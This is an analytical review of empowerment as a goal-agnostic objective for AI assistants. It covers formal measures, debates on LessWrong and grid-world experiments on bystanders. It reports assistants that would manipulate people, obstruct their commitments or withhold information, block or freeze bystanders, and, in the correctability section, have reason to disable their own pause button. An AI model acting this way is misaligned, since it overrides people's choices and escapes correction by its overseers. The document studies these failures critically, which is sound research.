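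Franzmeyer and colleagues can use the theorem to argue that agents with many different goals will often prefer to keep options open. They mix up the two actions in one sentence of their summary, but then name the right one. However, their conclusion that an optimal agent will prefer an action if it leads to more states doesn't follow from the theorem.

Suppose a left turn always leads to room L, while a right turn leads to room A or B at random. The right turn can reach more states, but it offers no copy of the left turn's reliable future. If the three rooms' values come from the same uniform distribution, each turn is better half the time. Franzmeyer and colleagues' entropic choice measure still gives the right turn 1 bit and the left turn 0.

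The theorem also concerns optimal agents, whereas the assistant measures choice under the other agent's actual policy, often over only a few steps. An agent may not know how to use all of its options. Turner and colleagues describe a state with two valuable exits hidden among an astronomical number of actions. An optimal agent has more power there, but a real agent would have more power in a state with fewer exits, provided it could find them.

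The count also gives every assignment of values equal weight, although people want the kitchen more often than the broom cupboard.

### The worst case

Suppose an assistant can unlock either the corridor to room L or the corridor to rooms A and B. If all three rooms are equally popular, unlocking the corridor to A and B helps two thirds of people, but anyone who wants L can't reach it. An assistant that chooses by tossing a coin gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of reaching the room they want. This lowers the average chance of success from 67 to 50 per cent but raises the lowest from zero to 50 per cent. An assistant that maximises empowerment is not rewarded for making this trade.

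An assistant that only adds options is guaranteed not to leave the person worse off, whatever their goal, as long as the person picks the best option and the assistant changes nothing else. If room L stays open and the assistant also opens rooms A and B, the best available room is at least as good as before. Du and colleagues' robot could open doors without closing any. But pushing a block out of one cell puts it in another, so a block-moving assistant often has to remove one option to add another.

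Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove a worst-case result about mutual information in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. An agent prepares a starting behaviour before it knows its reward function, and an adversary then chooses the reward function hardest to adapt to. The agent's loss is the reward it misses out on plus the divergence between its new behaviour and its starting one. The starting behaviour with the lowest worst-case loss is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information, and that loss equals the maximum mutual information.

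This result describes how an agent should prepare in a given environment and gives no reason to add options. An agent that can reach four rooms should prepare equally for all of them, and its worst-case cost is 2 bits. If it can reach only one, the cost is zero because it has nothing to adapt to. The worst-case cost therefore rises with empowerment. Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the skills that maximise mutual information can omit the best behaviour for some reward functions, however many skills the agent learns.

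### What more information would buy

A stronger guarantee requires some information about the person. With even approximate probabilities for their goals, the assistant could maximise the chance of success directly. If its probabilities put 5 per cent of the weight on the wrong goals, it can overestimate its chosen action's chance of success by at most 5 percentage points and underestimate the best action's by at most 5. Its success rate is therefore within 10 points of the best possible, whereas maximising empowerment offers no comparable guarantee.

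Feedback can support a guarantee about one person. If someone reports whether they succeeded on each of 185 independent attempts, their true success rate is within 10 percentage points of the observed rate with 95 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. But showing that the assistant helped would take another 185 attempts without it, and the estimate is no longer valid if the person's goals or habits change.

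A better description of the state would make empowerment more informative. In the example of the 1,024 points, counting all points within a centimetre of a common centre as one state removes the trivial 10 bits, and someone whose reward changes by at most 1 unit per metre loses at most 0.02 units. But the designer has to know roughly what scale of distance people care about. A centimetre that hardly matters when someone is standing in a kitchen can matter a great deal when a surgeon is cutting.

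## When do more options work against the person being helped?

Many things people want involve giving up options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. Having a child leaves the family far fewer places to go on holiday, so an assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to obstruct that decision. Myers and colleagues think this kind of conflict may be the main risk of the approach.

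Suppose a couple can go on holiday to any of 16 places, or to any of 4 if they have a child. The state records only where they go and whether they have a child. While they are free to decide, they can reach 20 states within a year, so their empowerment is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. After they have a child, their empowerment is 2 bits every year. An assistant rewarded for the couple's empowerment therefore receives the most reward if they could have a child at any time but never do.

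If the assistant expects them to go ahead, it earns more by taking the option away. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a couple who have a child in the first year bring the assistant

4.32 + (0.9 × 2) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 22.3 bits

in total. If the assistant makes having a child impossible, the couple keep their 16 destinations and the total is 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 bits. A fuller description of the state would include things only parents can do, and these might tip the balance the other way. But people don't usually decide to have a child by counting what parents can do.

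The lander hovers and the corridor gets blocked for the same reason. A landed craft and an agent in a dead end both have few places to go next, and the objective does not reward reaching the goal.

### Longer horizons and softer maximisation

A longer horizon solved the corridor problem for Franzmeyer and colleagues because the agent could walk out again. Parents can't undo having a child, so looking further ahead doesn't change the result for the couple. A longer horizon does help when a commitment leads to more options later. For example, medical students give up most of their free evenings for years but can then work as doctors almost anywhere. An assistant with a one-year horizon would discourage them, but one with a twenty-year horizon might not.

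A horizon can also be too long. Stephen Zhao considered a research project on human empowerment and decided against it, partly because of conflicts like these. He points out that an assistant with a very long horizon would never let people spend their money, because saving it keeps more options open. He also expects odd results around any fixed cut-off. With a ten-year horizon, the assistant would ignore a pension that starts in eleven years.

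Another proposed safeguard is to have the agent favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham have a robot choose each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term score in bits and β sets how strongly the robot favours high scores. They don't want β too high, because any measure of power will almost certainly miss something important.

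Softer maximisation can limit the damage from small errors in the score, but not from errors as large as the one in the couple's example. The two totals there differ by 17.7 bits, so with β = 1 a robot that used them as scores would be about 210,000 times as likely to prevent the child as to allow it. With β = 0.1, it would be only 3.4 times as likely, but it would also be nearly indifferent to real help, choosing an action worth one extra bit over a useless one only 52 per cent of the time.

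### When someone has made up their mind

Zhao gives the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Both give up their freedom of movement because the trip or the protest requires it. Zhao suggests that an assistant could normally increase a person's empowerment, then switch to goal inference when it detects that the person is committing to a course of action, though he expects this approach to cause many problems of its own.

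Heitzig and Potham suggest a more gradual version. They measure a person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where the sum covers every goal g the person might have. C_g is the probability that the person would reach g if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ gives extra weight to goals they can reach reliably, and Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural value for it. All possible goals count equally at first. The robot could then weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update the weights as it watches them.

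Suppose someone has five possible goals, one of which is to make an irreversible commitment that rules out the other four. If each goal has a weight of 0.2, making the commitment achieves a goal with a weight of 0.2, while preventing it keeps goals with a total weight of 0.8 within reach. An assistant that looks ahead therefore has a reason to prevent the commitment. If the person's behaviour raises the commitment's weight to 0.9, the totals become 0.9 and 0.1, and the assistant has a reason to help. The assistant's incentive switches from preventing the commitment to helping with it when the weight passes 0.5.

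This removes the conflict, but only by bringing back the need to infer the person's goals. Someone acting on impulse can look just like someone who has thought about a decision for years. If the assistant mistakes the first for the second, it may help the person do something they can't undo.

Even with equal weights, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the robot some reason to allow commitments, because C_g depends on what the robot will do. If the robot would always block the commitment, the person can't reach that goal, and their power today is log₂ 4 = 2 bits instead of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. But this loss of 0.32 bits is small compared with the 2 bits the person would keep afterwards by not committing. The robot's behavior therefore depends on how much weight it gives to the future.

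### An undecided person can score higher

Effective empowerment and immediate choice create another problem, even when every decision is reversible. Suppose someone in a hall with four rooms wants coffee but doesn't know which room has it. The assistant can put up a sign listing what each room contains.

Without the sign, the person picks a room at random, and their next action has an entropy of 2 bits. With the sign, they go to the right room with probability 0.97 and to each of the others by mistake with probability 0.01. The entropy is then

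0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits.

Immediate choice is this entropy, and effective empowerment can't exceed it. The assistant therefore loses 1.76 bits of reward by putting up the sign. If the person returns to the hall after every wrong choice and tries again in the same way, they need four tries on average without the sign, which earn the assistant 8 bits before discounting. With the sign they need just over one, which earns it about 0.25 bits. The assistant can learn this without knowing anything about coffee, just by finding that people are more predictable when the sign is up.

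The effect is weaker when an assistant serves many people with different goals. If visitors want the four rooms equally often and walk straight to the right one, their actions as a group still have almost 2 bits of entropy. The effect is stronger when the assistant serves one person with steady habits, or when the state reveals what the person wants, such as by showing them holding an empty cup. An assistant that knows its user well may therefore gain more by keeping them unsure.

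Experiments have so far linked having more choice to doing better, not worse. When Franzmeyer and colleagues paired their apple-gathering agent with a cooperative partner, the agent's immediate choice averaged 55 per cent of the maximum, compared with 19 per cent with a random partner. Its choice was higher when it could head for several apples than when it had to wait beside one for help. In the game of tag, the runner's immediate choice averaged 57 per cent when it did well and 27 per cent when it did badly.

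But these experiments could hardly have revealed the problem with the sign. The policies of the agents being helped were fixed, so an assistant could change their situations but not their knowledge or goals. In the game of tag, the runner couldn't see its protectors. An assistant that works with people, however, can withhold information from them or distract them.

Other measures avoid the problem:

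| Measure | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Immediate choice | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Discrete choice (states the person might reach) | 4 | 4 |
| Empowerment (the 2005 maximum) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, with ζ = 2 | 0.32 bits | 2.25 bits |

Discrete choice stays the same because it ignores how likely the person is to enter each room, but it is hard to estimate in large environments. The 2005 maximum stays the same because it ignores what the person actually does, but it takes a lot of computation. Designers can also base the calculation on a simulated person who moves at random, as Du and colleagues did. The assistant then gains nothing by confusing the real person, but random moves are a poor model of what people can do.

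Only goal-attainment power gives the assistant a reason to put up the sign. People can reach the room they want with probability 0.97 with the sign and 0.25 without it. The figures in the table count staying in the hall as a goal the person has already reached, and they leave out the discount for delay. To calculate goal-attainment power, the assistant needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one. Goal inference also needs both, but here the assistant doesn't have to work out which goal the person has.

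### Cannell's case for empowerment

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that empowerment aligns with people's own goals over long horizons. Whatever people ultimately want, they first need to stay alive, learn, and gain wealth and influence. As they plan further ahead, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on what he calls a "golden path". A very capable AI could follow this path for people without a detailed model of their values. Such a model might be wrong or go out of date, but empowerment would be useful for whatever people came to want.

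This argument is more convincing for the beginning of a plan than for the end. Suppose someone can either buy a dinner now worth 1 unit of enjoyment, or invest the money and buy one worth 2 units in twenty years. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the later dinner is worth 2 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.72 units today, so they eat now. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth about 1.64, so they invest, as an empowerment assistant would advise. But the investment is valuable to them only because they will eventually eat the dinner, and after twenty years the assistant would tell them to invest again. Cannell himself writes that agents with different aims will make similar plans at first and diverge later.

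Charlie Steiner raised this objection in a comment on the essay. He wrote that an AI that wanted him to be powerful would oppose any use of that power that might deplete it, and would prefer to persuade or alter him to want nothing but power. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed and compared two things the AI could do on a Monday. It could gather resources and give them to someone on Tuesday, or it could brainwash that person into being more power-hungry so that they gathered more resources themselves. Byrnes couldn't see how a formula for empowerment would rank the first option higher.

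An assistant trained to increase a person's empowerment could still have a reason to brainwash them, even under the 2005 definition, which takes a maximum over the ways the person could act. Changing what someone wants doesn't immediately change what they could do, so their empowerment stays the same at first. But their new behaviour takes them to states with more wealth and influence, and an assistant that adds up empowerment over many years is rewarded for the greater empowerment they have there.

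Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would gain more by producing wealth for them directly than by changing them to produce it. This may often be true, but it is a prediction about which strategy works better, and the objective doesn't forbid changing people. Cannell also accepts that an AI might eventually change people's minds if their minds were limiting their empowerment, though he expects most such changes to be in their long-term interest. He writes that an AI serving a few specific people might try to end reproduction, which is close to the outcome Myers and colleagues warn about.

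### Enjoyment, submarines and other people

Byrnes also objected to the essay's explanation of human motives. Cannell had written that fun, curiosity and social status serve empowerment. This could mean either that people want power and learn that status is a way to get it, or that evolution made people want status for its own sake because their ancestors gained power from it. Byrnes accepted only the second reading, and Cannell mostly agreed. This concession is important because if people want fun or friendship for its own sake, an assistant that aims only to empower them is aiming at something different from what they want, however the desire evolved.

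Cannell thinks the values that differ most from empowerment are also the ones most likely to change as humanity changes. Byrnes replied that these are the values that determine whether the future is worth having, so how they change matters a great deal.

Zhao used the hovering lander as evidence that empowerment isn't safe to maximise. Cannell answered that the researchers had chosen a bad setting and that the game was too short to test his claim. In a more realistic game, a craft with limited fuel would crash if it kept hovering, and a pilot who landed safely would have years of life ahead, so landing would maximise long-term empowerment. Cannell is probably right about that pilot, but his answer works only because landing happens to lead to more options. It doesn't help someone whose goal leaves them with fewer options in the long run.

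Cannell argued that most spending, including the tourists' submarine trip, converts one kind of power into another. The tourists pay money but come home with a good story, which helps them socially. He accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception. But if a good story counts as power, almost any purchase can be described as an increase in power, which makes the claim hard to test. An actual assistant would need a state description that assigned the story a specific number of bits.

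His solution for such cases is to use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He expects short-term wants to be easier to learn. He also suggested matching the assistant's discount rate to the person's, but warned that discounting too much would break the convergence he relies on. But empowerment can fail in the long term too. Raising a child takes about two decades, and many people want to do it even if it leaves them with less money and less freedom for the rest of their lives.

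The hardest exchange began when JenniferRM, another commenter, asked how the AI would react if she decided to end her life after centuries of a good one. Cannell said that an AI optimising only for her empowerment would never want her to give up. He saw this as an advantage of the idea, because he thinks a desire to die comes from suffering that people would rather have relieved. Zhao replied that euthanasia is legal in several countries and that he considers it morally right in some situations. JenniferRM's wider point, which doesn't depend on that disagreement, was that if people would have to overpower or negotiate with the AI to give up all their options, they would probably have to do the same to give up a few.

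Cannell also conceded that maximising one individual's empowerment could be a tragic failure, since people care about others too. An assistant that counts only one person's options may also harm everyone else. Cannell proposed that an AI should empower humanity, or agents in general, but left open how to combine different people's interests. With these changes, his position is much closer to the hybrids of empowerment and goal inference than his essay's title suggests.

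### Options people would regret

Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make their own decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome. But good parents also restrict some options for safety, such as by putting a gate at the top of the stairs. An assistant for adults faces a similar decision about whether to restrict options when someone asks for something dangerous.

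Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to provide the means of self-harm only if it believes the person will most probably not use them that way. Any assistant that adds up future empowerment makes a similar trade. For example, suppose someone has 4 bits of empowerment every year, and a motorbike would raise this to 4.5. Each year they ride, there is a probability q of an accident that permanently reduces their empowerment to 1 bit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total with the motorbike is

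V = (4.5 + 9q) / (0.1 + 0.9q),

compared with 40 without it. The two are equal when q is about 1.9 per cent. The assistant would therefore provide the motorbike at a yearly risk of 1 per cent and refuse it at 3 per cent.

This threshold depends on the discount factor and on how many bits the designer's description assigns to life after the accident, not on how much the person enjoys riding. Someone who loves motorbikes and would accept a 3 per cent risk can't have one, while someone who barely wants one gets it at 1 per cent. A goal-agnostic assistant can therefore be as paternalistic as one with a detailed theory of what is good for people, even though its designer never meant to judge anyone's choices.

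Mistakes are easier to deal with, because people generally want help avoiding them. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that carries out one of two irreversible commands and can first ask for confirmation. If the person presses the wrong button one time in ten and success is discounted by 1 per cent for each step of delay, their discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 when the robot obeys at once, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two. The second confirmation lowers the figure slightly because it adds delay and accidental refusals. The robot in this example considers only the person's present power. A robot that also counted their power after the command would have another reason to delay, since they can still change their mind until it acts.

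Too many options can also cause mistakes. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person choosing from a menu of k options is Boltzmann-rational, so the chance of picking the right one falls as the menu grows. With a reliability β of 3, the chance is 87 per cent with 4 options, 53 per cent with 19 and 17 per cent with 100. Goal-attainment power is highest at about 19 options, whereas the 2005 maximum keeps rising with every option added. But 19 is a compromise across all the goals the person might have, and someone whose favourite is already among the first 4 would be better off with the shorter menu.

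People sometimes ask to have fewer options. Someone who is giving up smoking might tell an assistant never to bring cigarettes into the house. An assistant with a short horizon would count this as a loss of options. One with a long horizon might agree to the request because smoking shortens lives, but for the same reason it would refuse to buy cigarettes for someone who doesn't want to quit.

Even if the assistant only counts options and leaves the rest to the person, its designer has to make value judgements about which differences between outcomes count, how far ahead to look and how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham treat any condition of the world as a possible goal, partly because it is hard to list the capabilities that really matter. This is also a value judgement, because it gives a wish to stand in a cupboard the same weight as a wish to see one's children. People with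 different values may still find it easier to accept than a list of approved goals.

Someone might ask an assistant to keep cigarettes out of the house, then order a packet a week later. These preferences conflict, and the assistant needs a rule for deciding which to follow, whether it is trained to infer the person's goals or to increase their control.

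## What happens to bystanders when the assistant serves one person?

An assistant that keeps cigarettes out of a shared house affects everyone who lives there. Most experiments on goal-agnostic assistance include only one person, so they can't show whether giving that person more control takes some away from someone else. *When Empowerment Disempowers*, first posted by Yang and colleagues in November 2025, includes a bystander, someone who shares the environment but whom the assistant is not trained to help. Their 2026 revision added a theorem and a larger set of experiments.

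Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) were motivated by caregiving. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, they point out that a carer often wants to make someone more independent in general, which is what empowerment is supposed to measure. But care usually takes place around relatives and other carers, and a helpful robot can get in their way.

Suppose a box traps a person in a corner, and a bystander is in a side room that opens onto a hallway. The assistant can push the box into an empty alcove or into the hallway. Either move lets the person reach 8 cells instead of 1, so their empowerment rises from 0 to 3 bits. But if the box is in the hallway, the bystander can reach only 3 cells instead of 12, and their empowerment falls from 3.58 to 1.58 bits. The assistant gets the same reward either way, so it has no reason to choose the alcove. If pushing the box into the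 hallway let the person reach a ninth cell, the assistant would choose the hallway, even though the person would gain only 0.17 bits more than with the alcove and the bystander would lose 2.

### Measuring the loss

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as a fall in the bystander's effective empowerment compared with what it would be under a reference assistant. If E_B(s) is the bystander's effective empowerment in state s, their total under an assistant with policy π is

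J_B(π) = the expected value of Σ γᵗ E_B(s_t),

and the bystander is disempowered when J_B is lower with the trained assistant than with the reference. In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts at random.

To estimate E_B, the program tries each of the bystander's possible first actions many times. The bystander then moves at random for the rest of a three-step horizon, while everyone else moves at random throughout. The program records where the bystander ends up and calculates how much this reveals about their first action.

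As with AvE's trial runs, the estimate misses much of a person's control because some of the moves are random. Someone on a long line of cells who steps left or right three times can choose among four final positions, which is 2 bits. If they choose only the first step and the other two are random, the final position gives just 0.31 bits of information about that choice. The estimate therefore measures freedom of movement close by, and doesn't account for whether the bystander wanted to go through the blocked hallway.

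### A theorem about trade-offs

The theorem concerns actions that help one person at another's expense. An action counts as a trade-off if, compared with what the reference assistant would do, it raises the assisted person's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. A random assistant will sometimes take such actions by accident, so the relevant quantity is how much more often the trained assistant takes them, with later steps counting for less.

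With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights of all future steps add up to 100. Suppose states where a trade-off is available account for 10 of that 100. If the assistant takes the trade-off in those states with probability 0.8, and a random assistant would take it with probability 0.2, the excess over the random assistant is 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6. The bystander ends up disempowered when this excess is too large for the assistant's other actions to make up for the harm.

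The theorem is nearly true by definition, since an assistant that keeps taking actions that reduce the bystander's control will leave the bystander with less of it. It doesn't show how often a building allows actions that help the assisted person but reduce the bystander's control, or whether an assistant will learn to take them. There is some reason to expect that it will, because the assistant's reward gives no weight to the bystander's control, so any gain for the assisted person outweighs any loss to the bystander. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

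### 400 small grids

Yang and colleagues built a set of test environments called Disempower-Grid. Each is a grid with walls, movable boxes, an assistant, an assisted person and a bystander. The assisted person and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal, and neither loses anything when the other succeeds. Both use a fixed rule to plan a path to their goal.

For the main experiment, a program generated 400 random layouts on 5 × 5 grids. It put the assisted person in a cell with few free neighbours and placed boxes beside them. It kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's route and discarded any layout in which the bystander couldn't reach their goal. Moving the boxes can therefore help the assisted person a lot but also do the bystander a lot of harm.

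Two of the four assistants walk around the grid and move boxes next to them. One can only push boxes, and the other can also pull them. The third assistant has no body and can move any box on the grid. The fourth can also freeze the bystander for a few steps.

Each version was trained separately with two objectives, the assisted person's empowerment and the person's success in reaching their goal. The assistant trained with the second objective observes the goal, so it represents a goal-inferring assistant that always guesses right. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

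| Assistant | Maximises the person's empowerment | Pursues the person's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walks and moves adjacent boxes (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Has no body and moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that knew the person's goal and pursued it harmed bystanders more often in every version. These results suggest that disempowerment comes from serving only one person, whereas the 2025 paper had presented it as a problem with goal-agnostic objectives.

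The percentages depend on the layout generator, so they are not estimates of how often this would happen in homes. They also don't measure how much control the bystander lost in each layout.

### How bystanders lose control

A walking assistant can physically block a bystander. After freeing the assisted person, it may stop on the cell that the bystander is trying to reach. An assistant that maximises the assisted person's empowerment has no information that the cell is anyone's goal, and it gets no reward for leaving.

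Boxes cause more lasting trouble. In one of the hand-designed layouts from 2025, the assistant pushed a box to the right to free the person, and the box blocked the hallway the bystander needed. The assistant could have pulled it back but never did. Yang and colleagues note that the person would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. The same thing happened with all four goal-agnostic objectives they tried, including discrete and entropic choice.

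The researchers originally thought that disempowerment required a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. In the generated layouts, assistants also created bottlenecks by moving boxes out of the assisted person's way and into an open area. An assistant can also leave a bystander trapped behind boxes. Freeing the bystander would take several moves and earn the assistant no reward, unless the bystander's absence somehow hindered the assisted person.

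Weaker assistants aren't necessarily safer. In another hand-designed layout, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It gave the assisted person less help than an assistant that could do both, but it harmed the bystander about as much. It also couldn't undo a bad push, since a box against a wall may have no free side to push from.

More ability doesn't always mean more harm. Among assistants that maximised empowerment, the two without bodies disempowered bystanders least often, even though they had more ways to do so. An assistant without a body can't stand in a hallway or on a goal, and it can clear a path by moving whichever box is most convenient. This gives it more ways to help the assisted person without hurting anyone.

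### Why freezing depends on the objective

The ability to freeze the bystander raised the rate of disempowerment from 58 to 96 per cent when the assistant pursued the person's goal, but the rate fell from 31 to 27 per cent when the assistant maximised empowerment.

For an assistant that pursues a goal, a moving bystander is mainly a possible source of delay. Suppose the person can reach their goal in 10 steps, or in 12 if they have to wait for the bystander to leave a narrow passage. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth 0.904 in the first case and 0.886 in the second. Freezing the bystander before they enter the passage gains 0.018, and even this small gain is enough to favor freezing because the assistant isn't penalized for the bystander's lost time. Once the boxes are out of the way, the assistant may have nothing more useful to do than freeze the bystander.

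Freezing the bystander is less useful to an assistant that maximises empowerment over three steps. The bystander affects the person's score only when the two could get in each other's way within those steps. Freezing a nearby bystander can raise the score by making the person's next position more predictable, but it can also leave an obstacle in a cell the person could have used. The assistant can usually raise the score by moving another box instead, and can't do both at once.

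This probably explains most of the difference, but an empowerment objective doesn't rule out freezing. In a hand-designed layout from 2025, an assistant rewarded only for the assisted person's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander more and more often during training, and the person's empowerment rose as the freezing increased.

The 27 per cent may also look better than it should because it comes from a comparison with a random assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. Suppose it keeps the bystander frozen a fifth of the time, and the bystander has 1 bit of empowerment when free to move and none when frozen, for an average of 0.8 bits. A trained assistant that never freezes anyone, but blocks enough routes to leave the bystander with 0.9 bits, then counts as harmless, even though the bystander has 0.1 bits less than with no assistant at all. Anyone deciding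 whether to bring an assistant into a shared house would learn more from a comparison with one that does nothing.

### Counting the bystander's control too

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's control. Yang and colleagues tried this by having the assistant maximise the sum of the assisted person's and the bystander's empowerment, which they call joint empowerment.

The experiment used 110 variations of a single hand-designed layout. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, but the goals moved, and so did the keys people had to collect before entering them. An assistant that maximised only the assisted person's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box there.

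In those 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. An appendix to the 2025 version reverses the split, with an increase in 51 layouts and no increase in 55. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended only about 2 per cent higher than with a random assistant. The main benefit of the joint objective was that it prevented large losses of the bystander's empowerment.

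When the assistant used the joint objective, the bystander earned significantly more reward than with the assistant that served only one person, and the assisted person earned significantly less. In the original layout, both still did better than with a random assistant.

It's unclear whether protecting bystanders has to lower the reward of the person being helped. In the hallway example, the assistant could have helped the person just as much without blocking anyone, yet the joint objective lowered the person's reward in that layout too. Perhaps a sum of two noisy estimates is harder to learn from, or a move that helps both people takes more steps to find. Better training could reduce the loss in either case, but not if the two people need the same space.

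An assistant that maximizes the sum of the two scores will still reduce the bystander's control if the assisted person gains more than the bystander loses. For example, it will take 1 bit from the bystander to give the assisted person 1.5 bits, because the sum rises by 0.5 bits. Equal weights are only one way of combining people's interests. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as more people come and go.

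Yang and colleagues credit the joint objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but that paper instead uses the mutual information between everyone's combined actions and the next state. Suppose two people each have a switch for the same lamp, which is on only when the switches are in different positions. If both people set their switches at random, neither switch alone gives any information about the lamp, so their individual scores sum to zero. Together the switches determine the lamp's state exactly, so the combined score is 1 bit.

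The combined score would not by itself protect a bystander. If the assisted person has 4 bits of control over outcomes and the bystander has none, the score is still 4 bits. Van der Heiden and colleagues used the score to help agents on a team respond to one another, and it led to higher rewards in their cooperative tasks. But those agents shared a reward, so none of them had a separate goal that the others could obstruct.

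### When making room costs little

Protecting bystanders can require much less sacrifice. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a robot to move through a crowd of five simulated pedestrians. They rewarded it both for reaching its destination safely and for the pedestrians' empowerment, which falls when the robot gets in their way.

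The pedestrians reached their destinations in 9.1 seconds on average around the robot trained with the empowerment reward, compared with 10.7 seconds around one trained without it. They were as fast as when they couldn't see the robot and so never had to avoid it. The robot trained with the reward took 10.9 seconds to reach its own destination, instead of 10.6. The other robot had learned that people would step aside for it, whereas this one sometimes waited and let them pass. Thirty people who each controlled one pedestrian in the simulator also rated it the most considerate of the three robots they tried.

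The difference from Disempower-Grid is probably how long the conflict lasts. A robot that waits a second gives the pedestrian room and then continues, but a box in the only hallway stays there until someone moves it. An assistant that moves furniture or changes shared settings is more like the case of the box.

A designer could also measure bystanders' control without putting it in the assistant's reward. Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, used pedestrians' empowerment to compare four ways of steering a robot through a simulated crowd, and found significant differences between them. A similar test could reveal a blocked hallway before anyone installed the assistant, whatever objective its designer had used. The test would need a longer time horizon than these two navigation studies, which measure a pedestrian's influence over only the next step.

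### Real bystanders

In Disempower-Grid, neither the bystander nor the assisted person can ask the assistant to move the box, and both keep following their planning rules however it behaves. In a real house, someone would probably push the box back or switch the assistant off, which would limit the harm. But people can also adapt in ways that hide the harm, because a relative who has learned to avoid the hallway loses nothing further when a box blocks it.

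The size of the grids matters too. In a space of 25 cells, a single box can cut off a large part of the area, and there are few harmless places to put it. A larger building would usually have more harmless places, though hospital corridors and small kitchens also have bottlenecks. Nobody knows yet whether the percentages would be higher or lower in real buildings.

Assistants built on language models affect bystanders in ways that have little to do with movement. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that came to involve other people. They recorded 123 roles for these other people, and in 23 of them the person never operated the assistant. Some were mentioned in the user's emails or documents. Others were near enough for a microphone or camera to pick up. In one case, a voice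 assistant could mistake a bystander's interjection for part of the user's request. The review included only studies that described a risk, so its counts don't show how common such problems are.

A measure based on positions would miss most of this. If an assistant reveals a colleague's medical history while answering an email, the colleague can still reach all the same rooms over the next three steps. They may have much less control over their career a year later, but the assistant could detect that only with a longer horizon and a state that records who knows what.

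Protecting bystanders in this way also requires information about them. To estimate how much control a visitor has, an assistant has to track where they are and what they can do, and the visitor may never have agreed to that. Chen and colleagues list this kind of sensing among the ways assistants involve people who don't use them.

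## Can one objective serve many people and keep the assistant correctable?

An assistant that serves several people needs a rule for weighing one person's control against another's. It also needs a reason to let people stop it, since its estimates of their control may be wrong. Early proposals tried to make helpers safer by combining several kinds of empowerment. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have since designed one formula meant to share power fairly and keep the assistant correctable. They prove several of its properties, but under it a useful assistant can still have a strong reason to disable its own pause button.

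### Empowerment for the machine itself

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a companion for the player of a dungeon game in which both can walk, shoot and die. On each turn, the companion takes the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.2 × its own empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment.

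Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. Here the channel runs from the companion to the player, so transfer empowerment is high when the companion can affect what the player perceives.

The player's empowerment gives the companion a reason to shoot the player's attackers, because a dead player has no empowerment. The companion's own empowerment gives it a reason to stay alive so that it can help later. If it maximized only its own empowerment, it would avoid narrow corridors, where it has few moves, and lose the player, but transfer empowerment makes it follow the player.

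When enemies threatened both of them and the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first and then rescued the player. The companion sacrificed itself when the player had only one health point left. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment and judged the behaviour by eye in a few staged scenes.

The companion's own empowerment also made it tend to flee from the player, because the calculation treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers solved this by having the companion ignore any player action that would probably kill it.

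*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applies the same three ingredients to robots. In Isaac Asimov's stories, the Three Laws require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. The paper replaces protection with the person's empowerment, obedience with transfer empowerment and self-preservation with the robot's own empowerment. Transfer empowerment is measured from the person to the robot, so it rises when the robot responds reliably to what the person does, which lets the person learn to direct it with gestures. Measuring it in the opposite direction could reward the robot for taking control away from the person.

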